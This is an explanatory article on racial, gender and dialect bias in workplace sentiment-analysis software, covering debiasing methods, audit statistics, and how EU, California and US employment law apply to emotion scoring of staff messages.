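In any single survey of a small team, chance affects the average score more than bias does. The average of ten comments, one per person, has a standard error of 0.047. Over many surveys, the effect of chance tends to even out, but the manager of a team with many members of group B keeps losing points.

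Chat data can give one person a lot of weight. According to Aware, the most active 20% of authors write over 67% of a company's messages. In a team of ten, that could mean that two people write two-thirds of the team's messages. If one of them is the team's only member of group B and writes a third of the messages, the bias lowers the team's score by 0.01, compared with 0.003 if everyone wrote equally often.

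Aware also adjusts its results to what is normal in each company, using about two weeks of messages. A company-wide adjustment raises or lowers everyone's score by the same amount, so the difference between groups A and B remains. If the software has the same bias everywhere, a company with a larger share of group B employees than the benchmark organisations will also look unhappier than they do.

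### Distress that the software misses

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If the software adds 0.03 to group B's scores, it flags 6.3% of their comments instead of 9.1%. It misses 57 of the 182 comments that should trigger an alert.

The employer may then send help to the wrong place. Suppose two warehouses each produce 500 survey comments, and 100 at the first and 130 at the second express distress. The software misses 20% of these comments at the first warehouse and 40% at the second, where more of the staff belong to a group whose writing it misclassifies. It finds 80 such comments at the first and 78 at the second, so the warehouses look almost the same. An employer who can afford only one counsellor may send them to the first, where the problem is smaller.

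False alarms are easier to discover than missed distress, because someone may read the flagged comments and notice that they are harmless, while nobody has a reason to check comments the software has marked as neutral. To catch more negative comments, Microsoft suggests lowering the threshold for the negative label, though this also produces more false positives. A lower threshold would probably find more distress at both warehouses, but it would not necessarily close the gap between them. To find out, the employer would have to read a random sample of unflagged comments from each warehouse.

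### Reports without names

Vendors often present reports on groups as a safeguard. Granger told *Human Resources Director* that listening to employees differs from monitoring them because it is open, combines people's answers and does not lead to punishment. Leaving out names can protect an employee from a manager who resents criticism. But it does not correct the software's errors, which occur before the report combines the scores.

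Hiding small groups' results may make a bias harder to detect. Many survey tools show results for a group only if enough people have answered. Suppose 3 of the 12 people in a team belong to group B, and the report hides their separate result but still counts their comments. The bias lowers the team's score by 0.0075, and the manager can't see where the drop came from. The manager also can't ask an anonymous writer whether a comment was a joke.

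A bias in a group report can still affect individuals. Managers whose teams score badly may lose standing with their superiors, and employees whose distress doesn't show up may wait longer for help. If a report describes Black staff as angrier than they are, managers who read it may also start to treat their Black colleagues differently.

None of the news articles and vendor documents cited here describes a named employee who was harmed by a biased sentiment score. In the closest case they describe, reported by Human Resources Director, 26 Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity from keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, and used the scores to choose whom to lay off in 2026. A federal judge refused to stop the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case.

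The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no one has been harmed, because employees seldom see their scores. Jutta Williams of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence told Field that workers disciplined over a flagged message can't easily defend themselves without access to all the data.

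## Attempts to remove the bias

Developers have tried to correct bias at every stage of scoring, from the input text to the final score. Most of their methods deal with names and gendered words, and few help with dialect or with the emotions that software misses in men's writing.

### Masking names and pronouns

The simplest fix is to replace each name with a placeholder such as "the employee", and each "he" or "she" with "they", before scoring the text. "Ebony finished the audit early" and "Katie finished the audit early" then become the same sentence, so they must get the same score.

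However, neutral words also affect the score. Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, scored sentences such as "My wife is in an earthquake" with male, female and neutral words. SentimentR, a lexicon-based program, gave −0.20 for both "wife" and "husband" but 0.04 for "spouse". It gave −0.20 for "girlfriend" and "boyfriend" but 0.12 for "partner", which changed the label from negative to positive. Microsoft's Azure service rated the sentence 81% likely to be negative with "sister", 76% with "brother" and 61% with "sibling". In these cases, masking the person's gender with a neutral word would have changed the score more than switching the gender did.

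Masking also depends on a program that finds the names. If the program misses uncommon names more often than common ones, employees with uncommon names are more likely to have their scores affected by their names. Masking also doesn't address bias based on who wrote the comment, because it leaves the author's dialect, such as African American English (AAE), unchanged.

### Adjusting the word embeddings

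If a classifier scores names and pronouns through their embeddings, a developer can leave the text alone and change the embeddings. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked out how to do this for gender, using word2vec vectors from Google News. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", did the same for nine other pairs such as "woman" and "man", and extracted the main direction that the ten differences had in common. Call this direction g, with length 1. For a word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the part of its vector w that lies along g and stretched the rest back to length 1:

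w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

If a word's vector w is (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) and the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0), then w · g is 0.36. Subtracting 0.36g from w leaves (0, 0.48, 0.80), and rescaling to unit length gives (0, 0.51, 0.86). Words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", keep their gender component. A further step places both members of a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" at the same distance from every neutral word.

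Bolukbasi and colleagues then used the embeddings to generate analogies of the form "he is to x as she is to y", and asked ten people whether each one showed a gender stereotype. At least half of the raters saw a stereotype in 19% of the top 150 analogies before the change and in 6% afterwards. For example, "he is to doctor as she is to nurse" became "he is to doctor as she is to physician". The vectors did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

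Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias remained after the adjustment. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors and grouped their adjusted vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the adjustment. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 such words recovered the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. The adjustment removes one direction out of 300 and leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged. "Nurse" no longer lies closer to "she" than to "he", but it still lies close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", and a sentiment classifier can learn gender bias from those associations.

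The results for sentiment scores are also poor. In *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) built a classifier from GloVe vectors and the Hu and Liu lexicon, as Speer did, but used a small neural network instead of a linear equation. They used 94 names to test several methods of removing the bias. The gaps in the table are differences in average log-odds, and the last column compares Speer's sentences about Italian and Mexican food.

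| Repair | Accuracy | White and Black names | Female and male names | Italian and Mexican food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Bolukbasi's method | 94% | 6.85 | 4.33 | 3.44 |
| Removing 50 "name" directions | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| Training on altered names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Bolukbasi and colleagues designed their method for gender, so its failure on race is unsurprising, but it also closed less than a quarter of the gender gap. Removing 50 directions worked much better. Yurochkin and colleagues learned those directions from a list of about 11,000 baby names from New York City, so the directions captured how names differ in general. Speer's change to ConceptNet vectors had also narrowed the differences between names.

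*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) found that measuring the embeddings alone is not a reliable way to check such a repair. The researchers made embeddings deliberately more or less biased and measured each version with Caliskan's association test. They then used each version to train one application that worked out whom a pronoun refers to and another that detected hate speech. In most conditions, the association score had either no correlation or a negative correlation with the application's bias. The choice of embedding method could also reverse the bias. Before any adjustment, hate-speech detectors built on one method were 10 points more precise for attacks on men than for attacks on women, while those built on word2vec were 4 points less precise.

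Part of the mismatch came from the word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) points out that the earlier study compared associations with mathematics and the arts against errors about occupations. With word lists taken from the application's own test data, the paper found moderate to high correlations for some measures of application bias and little or no correlation for others. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence on the data in language models. One internal measure correlated strongly with application bias when both used the same dataset, but had almost no relationship with it (r² = 0.025) when the internal measure used a different one.

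None of these three studies tested sentiment scores. Still, a vendor's claim that it uses "debiased" embeddings is weak evidence that its product is unbiased, and an employer should ask for tests of the product's final scores.

### Training on swapped sentences

Another approach keeps the embeddings as they are and trains the classifier to ignore the difference between male and female words. For each training sentence, the developer adds a copy with the gendered words swapped and the label unchanged. *Reducing Bias in Sentiment Analysis Models Through Causal Mediation Analysis* (Da, Bossa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "this man made me feel angry" and "this woman made me feel angry", both labelled negative. After enough pairs, "man" and "woman" no longer help to predict the label.

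A stricter version adds a penalty during training:

total loss = prediction error + λ × difference between the two versions

The developer chooses λ, and a larger λ makes training favour fairness more. Suppose one set of weights has an error of 0.20 and a difference of 0.10, and another has an error of 0.22 and a difference of 0.01. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.210 and 0.221, so training favours the more biased weights. With λ at 1, they are 0.30 and 0.23, so it favours the fairer ones. The penalty can reduce accuracy. To limit this loss, Da and colleagues traced which parts of BERT carried the effect of gender, then retrained only those parts. They trained one model on sentences from film reviews and another on Amazon reviews, and tested both on the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Gender fairness improved noticeably, with no loss of accuracy.

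Yurochkin and colleagues used a related method for names that does not require writing out swaps (last row of the table above). At each training step, their program searched along the 50 name directions for the change to a word's vector that most damaged the prediction, then trained the classifier to get the altered version right. The race gap fell from 7.01 to 0.30, although only 32 of the baby names were among the 94 test names and the program had no information about anyone's race.

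Giving the program the 94 test names themselves reduced the race gap further, to 0.11, but the gap between Italian and Mexican food was 1.11 instead of 0.23. The classifier had learned to treat those names alike but had learned less about related words. A vendor that trains and tests its software on the same public list of names could make it look fairer than it is.

Swapping cannot correct the labels. If an annotator labeled a friendly AAE message as angry, the swapped copy keeps that label, and the classifier is trained on the mistake twice. Swapping words from a list also cannot turn AAE into standard English. A developer could train on pairs of translated messages, like those Kondapally and colleagues used to test for dialect bias, but would have to check that each translation expressed the same feeling as the original.

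### Better labels

Labels from people who know the dialect, or from the writers themselves, can correct the labeling mistakes that swapping carries over. The procedure is to find the texts that outsiders are likely to misread, have dialect speakers relabel them, and retrain the classifier. Dorn and colleagues had two sets of labels but did not use them to test this procedure. Latimer's extra training made only a small difference, but it added text and did not correct labels.

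LEIA, a classifier trained on self-labels (emotion labels that writers gave their own posts), still made more errors on men's posts than on women's. Accurate labels can't help a classifier detect a feeling that the writer left out of the text. They should help more with dialect, where the text expresses the feeling but the annotator misunderstands it.

An employer that buys a finished product can't relabel the training data, but it could ask who labelled it and whether any of the labellers spoke the dialects its staff use.

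### Correcting the finished scores

If the software lowers the score of every comment by group B by 0.03, as in the invented example in the previous section, adding 0.03 back removes the bias. Real errors are seldom so uniform. For example, software might give each comment an anger score. Angry comments average 0.70 in both groups, but calm comments average 0.30 in group A and 0.40 in group B, because the software mistakes some features of group B's English for anger. Within each group, the scores of angry comments and of calm comments each have a standard deviation of 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.50, the software wrongly marks 9% of group A's calm comments and 25% of group B's as angry, and it misses 9% of the angry comments in both groups.

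Raising the cut-off for group B to 0.60 reduces the group's false positives to 9%, but the software then misses 25% of the group's angry comments. This happens because the score doesn't separate the effect of dialect from that of anger, so a higher cut-off excludes some comments that are angry.

Adapting the classifier to each group can work better than moving a cut-off. *‘Slightly disappointing’ vs. ‘worst sh** ever’* (2025) applies this idea to Google Maps reviews by people from eight ethnic groups. The groups' language differed most in one-star reviews, so ordinary classifiers struggled to label them correctly. Training a classifier on balanced data and then adjusting it to account for the writers' ethnicity reduced the bias and improved overall performance. Strong complaints are also the comments an employer most needs to find, although employees have more reason to be polite than Google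 Maps reviewers do.

Either correction requires an employer to know each writer's group. Attaching race to survey comments would undermine a promise of anonymity, and many employees may decline to give it. *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media* (Wang and Singh, 2023) found that a standard repair could reduce bias on Twitter even when people's group had to be inferred, provided the inference was reliable. Inference may not be reliable at work. Suppose group B makes up 20% of staff, and a program that guesses from names correctly identifies 80% of group B but also wrongly assigns 10% of group A to it. A third of the people whose scores are raised would then belong to group A, and a fifth of group B would get no correction. The guesses could be much worse for Black Americans, most of whom do not have distinctively Black names.

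Yeganegi and colleagues avoid this problem for gendered words, because their method doesn't require knowing who the writer is. It scores the original text, a version with the genders swapped and a neutral version, and averages the three. SentimentR scored "My sister is in an earthquake" at −0.20, the version with "brother" at −0.04 and the version with "sibling" at −0.20. The corrected score is −0.15 whether the writer mentioned a sister or a brother. The method works with any program, including one whose workings a vendor keeps secret, but every text has to be scored three times.

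The correction doesn't change the score of a sentence that has no gendered words to swap. A sentence with "spouse" keeps its score of 0.04, while the same sentence with "wife" gets an average of −0.12. The correction also doesn't swap names, although a user could extend it to do so. In a collection of 10,053 posts about the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, only 137 contained gendered words, and the correction changed the overall results very little. It would apply more often in performance reviews, which are full of pronouns.

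### The US ban on adjusting test scores

Before 1991, many US employment offices compared applicants' aptitude-test results only with those of others in the same racial group, so the same raw score could earn a Black applicant a higher percentile than a white one. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended this by adding a rule to Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The rule bars employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when choosing people to hire or promote.

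Whether the rule applies to a sentiment score depends on how the employer uses the score. A chart of morale by department isn't used to select anyone, and a survey comment is hardly a test, so the rule probably doesn't cover correcting those scores by group. Software that scores a candidate's interview answers is much closer to a test. A score computed from a manager's written review and used to rank people for promotion falls between the two. The employee never took a test, but the score serves the same purpose as a test result. The statute doesn't define "test", so an employer that raised women's review scores by a fixed amount before a promotion round would be taking a legal risk, even if it had good evidence that the software had scored them too low.

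Masking, swapped training and Yeganegi's averaging look safer under this rule because they treat every text the same way, whoever it is about, whereas classifiers adapted to each ethnic group do not. For a promotion decision, the methods that use the person's group are therefore the riskiest legally. They are also the only ones here that try to correct finished scores for bias related to who wrote the text. Other laws may apply even where this one does not.

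### An audit an employer could run

An employer can use group data in an audit to measure bias without changing anyone's score. Before the audit, it should decide how large a gap would make it stop using the software and which type of error matters more. False positives are likely to matter more in alerts about hostility, and false negatives in finding staff in distress.

To test for bias by person mentioned, the employer could swap the names and pronouns in 200 real reviews, as in the example of Anna and Mark, preferably using several names per group. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average gap has a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.05 / √200, or about 0.007, which is small enough to detect a bias of 0.03. The employer should also count how many labels changed and check that the software detects feeling at all. VADER showed almost no gender bias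 on the Morocco posts because it labelled them all neutral, but Yeganegi and colleagues note that a program that labels everything neutral is not useful.

Testing for bias related to a writer's race or gender requires comments that the writers have labeled themselves. An outside firm could ask volunteers to each write one comment, choose the feeling it expresses from a list that includes "neutral", and state their race and gender. The employer would see only the totals.

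| | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm comments | 300 | 75 | |
| Calm but marked angry | 30 | 15 | |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% | 10 (0.3 to 19.7) |
| Angry comments | 100 | 25 | |
| Angry but missed | 20 | 7 | |
| False negative rate | 20% | 28% | 8 (−11 to 27) |

The intervals come from

gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p is each group's error rate and n the number of comments it is based on. The formula is approximate for groups this small. The software probably marks group B's calm comments as angry more often, but the true gap could be negligible or close to 20 points. On missed anger, the audit can't even show which group is worse off. An employer that reported only "no significant difference in false negatives" would be hiding how little it knew.

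Narrowing the first interval to 5 points either way would take about 390 calm comments from each group. Narrowing the second by the same standard would take about 560 angry comments from each group, which means more than 2,200 volunteers per group if a quarter of comments are angry. Few employers have that many staff in a minority group who would take part. A vendor could recruit enough volunteers across its clients and repeat the test each time it changed the model.

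## Law on emotion and sentiment analysis at work

Whether an employer may score staff messages for anger depends on where the staff work and how the employer uses the scores. Denise, a hypothetical Black employee, writes to colleagues partly in African American English (AAE). Her employer's dashboard rates every chat message for anger from 0 to 100 and shows managers each person's monthly average. Denise averages 60, while equally calm colleagues average 40. The table shows how the main laws would apply to her.

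| Law | Does it cover anger scores from written messages? | Applies from | Must she show a racial disparity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring emotions at work | No, in the European Commission's view | February 2025 | No |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Yes, if the scores help to evaluate individuals | December 2027 | No |
| California, AB 1883 | Probably | January 2027 | No |
| California, SB 947 | Probably, for discipline and dismissal | July 2027 | No |
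| California civil rights rules | Yes, in employment decisions | October 2025 | Yes, for a claim about a neutral tool |
| US Title VII | Yes, in employment decisions | Already in force | Yes, for a claim about a neutral tool |

### The European ban and written text

Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Pingen (2025), breaches of Article 5 can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

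Read literally, the ban covers Denise's dashboard, since the article doesn't mention faces or voices. The European Commission interprets it more narrowly in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Elsewhere the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban doesn't use that term, but the Commission limits it to biometric data too, so that all the Act's rules on emotion recognition have a similar scope.

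Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover a system that infers emotions from writing to define the style or tone of an article, because the system doesn't use biometric data. The same reason applies to a private message from an employee. But the ban does cover a system that infers emotions from the way someone types. Denise's employer could therefore score the words of her message for anger, but not the speed and rhythm of her typing.

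This reading is not final. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could adopt the literal reading. The Act's preamble supports the Commission's reading, because it ties the risk of discrimination to emotions inferred from biometric data. But the preamble also criticises the technology because people express emotion differently across cultures. That is just as true of writing, and software that mistakes AAE for anger fails to account for it.

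If the employer added video calls to the dashboard, it could not score the emotional tone of employees' voices or faces. It also could not justify this as concern for their welfare, since the Commission excludes general monitoring of stress from the medical and safety exception. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the ban may or may not cover a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions.

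Data protection law could restrict text scoring even where the ban doesn't. In a 2022 case described by the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority stressed that employees are in a weak position to object. It treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, so its reasoning did not depend on the special legal status of biometric data. A regulator could apply similar reasoning to Denise's messages, although reading emotion from a voice may seem more intrusive than reading it from text.

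### When a message score is high-risk

The AI Act also lists "high-risk" uses, which are legal but carry extra duties. Emotion recognition is on the list only when it uses biometric data. Text scoring can qualify under the employment heading, point 4 of Annex III, which covers systems intended to be used for decisions about promotion or dismissal, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

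Denise's dashboard probably qualifies if the vendor sells it for evaluating individuals. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not those that profile people, and giving each employee a monthly anger score is profiling. A tool that shows only the average mood of a large department has a better case for falling outside the heading. An employer that bought such a tool and began using it to evaluate individuals could become legally responsible as its provider, with the duties that normally fall on the vendor.

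A provider of a high-risk system must examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the system so that people can oversee it. An employer must assign trained people to that oversight and tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it. For Denise, the duty to examine the data matters most, because an examination could reveal that the labels came from annotators who misread AAE. The Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups' error rates.

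These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Until then, a vendor can sell the dashboard in the EU without meeting the high-risk requirements, though the ban is unchanged. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay may therefore have a longer effect, because it gives vendors more time to release systems that qualify for the exemption.

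In the meantime, Denise could rely on the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000. It prohibits apparently neutral practices that put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A claim under this rule is similar to a disparate impact claim in American law.

### California's ban on inferring emotions

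On paper, California has gone further than the EU. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The final text bars employers from using a workplace surveillance tool with AI for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state", or using such a tool to collect neural data, which means measurements of the nervous system (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). The law sets no start date, and most Californian laws without one take effect on 1 January of the following year (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026).

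The ban covers chat messages as well as faces, voices and neural data. A "workplace surveillance tool" is any system that collects employees' "data, activities, communications, actions, biometrics, or behaviors" other than by a person's direct observation. Chat messages are communications, which the definition lists separately from biometrics. On its plain wording, the ban will prevent Denise's employer from using the dashboard to infer that she is angry, whether or not the inference is correct, starting in January 2027.

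An employer could still argue that lawmakers had bodily signals in mind. According to a California Legislature analysis, the March 2026 version of the bill banned "emotion recognition technology" alongside facial and gait recognition. By the time the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed the bill, it instead banned inferences about a person's emotional state. The new wording describes what the employer learns rather than the technology it uses, which supports applying the ban to text.

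The law applies less clearly to sentiment labels than to anger scores. If software labels "The new rota is a mess" as negative, the vendor can say that it classified an opinion about the rota, not the writer's emotional state. That defence is weak for a dashboard that reports how angry a named employee is, but stronger for a survey tool that shows managers only the share of negative comments. However, a tool that labels each comment for anger before averaging the results has still made an inference about each writer, and the law has no explicit exception for reports without names.

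It is also unclear whether the law covers surveys, because employees choose to answer them. Its definition is broad enough to include survey software, but its examples are tools such as video and location tracking, and a court might hesitate to call a questionnaire surveillance. The law allows tools used "to ensure safety" but does not define the phrase. This exception seems to cover a search for violent threats but not a general anger score for every employee.

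Enforcement may be the law's weakest part. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the penalty is up to $500 per violation. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reports that Senate amendments removed employees' right to sue. But one sentence of the final text still names employees among those who may recover the penalty, so courts may have to decide what that sentence allows. They may also have to decide what counts as one violation. If an employer scores 1,000 messages from each of 200 employees, the maximum penalty is $100,000 if each employee counts as one violation and $100 million if each message does.

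### California's rules on automated decisions

Newsom signed a second law on the same day, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. It prohibits employers from relying solely on automated decision systems to discipline or dismiss someone, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, counted sentiment analysis of staff emails and chat among the systems covered, but it was apparently describing an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed.

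An employer may still rely primarily on such a system if a person corroborates the result. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, add that the employer must then give the employee a notice with the decision and, on request, describe the employee data it used. This would help Denise find out that anger scores played a part in her dismissal. The human check may help her less, because a manager who doesn't know AAE could misread her messages as the software did and confirm the score.

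If Denise missed a promotion because of the score, California's civil rights rules would help her because they cover more employment decisions than SB 947's rules on discipline and dismissal. The civil rights rules prohibit employers from using an automated decision system that discriminates on grounds such as race or sex, including a neutral system with an unjustified discriminatory effect. They also cover software that only assists a human decision. The rules took effect on 1 October 2025 and, as Fisher Phillips' *Top California workplace bills to watch in 2026* notes, strongly encourage bias audits.

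The rules don't require an audit, but they make testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case. A court can consider how good and recent the tests were, their results and what the employer did about them. A name-swapping test would be poor evidence in Denise's case because her case is about dialect. An employer that found excess false positives for Black staff and kept using the scores might be worse off than one that had found no problem. Employers must also keep the data from these systems for four years, which could allow an expert to compare the scores with the original messages.

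### Disparate impact in federal law

Title VII, the federal job discrimination law, has no specific rule on emotion analysis, but it allows claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another, even if the employer didn't intend this. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also restricts adjusting test scores by race.

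To have a claim, Denise would have to identify an employment practice, such as refusing promotion to anyone with a high anger score, and show that it disadvantages Black employees. A misleading chart alone would not be enough, but she would not have to prove that the software misread anyone. The employer would then have to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. That would be hard if the score reflected dialect rather than anger, and even an accurate anger score may have little to do with job performance. If the employer succeeded, Denise could still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less discriminatory impact.

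The choice of statistic can decide whether there appears to be a disparity. Suppose the score disqualifies 40 of 400 white employees and 20 of 100 Black employees from promotion. Black employees are twice as likely to be disqualified. But federal guidelines from 1978 compare the shares who pass, which are 80% and 90%. The ratio is 0.89, above the four-fifths (0.80) that agencies use as a rule of thumb. A significance test gives

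z = (0.20 − 0.10) / √(0.12 × 0.88 × (1/400 + 1/100)) = 2.75

where 0.12 is the share disqualified overall. Courts often treat a gap of more than about two standard errors as evidence of a disparity, so Denise could have a case despite passing rates that satisfy the four-fifths rule. With the same percentages among 40 white and 10 Black employees, z would be only 0.87. The software would be just as biased, but she would probably not be able to prove it from her employer's figures alone.

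The comparison also has to be by race, because Title VII doesn't protect dialects as such. Many Black employees write to colleagues in standard English, so including their scores would reduce the measured disparity.

In the Meta lawsuit reported by Human Resources Director, employees allege that the company used their scores to choose whom to lay off. That would link the scores to a job decision, a link that Denise's dashboard lacks. The allegations are unproven and concern productivity rather than anger. A productivity score would not by itself break California's ban on inferring emotions. To win a disparate-impact claim, employees in such a case would need to show that the scores disproportionately selected members of a protected group.

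Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates job discrimination, told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so Denise could still file a charge, get a right-to-sue notice from the commission and go to court herself. She would probably have to pay for the statistical work, and her lawyers would have to obtain the scores from her employer. In California, she could also complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, which enforces state law and isn't bound by the order.
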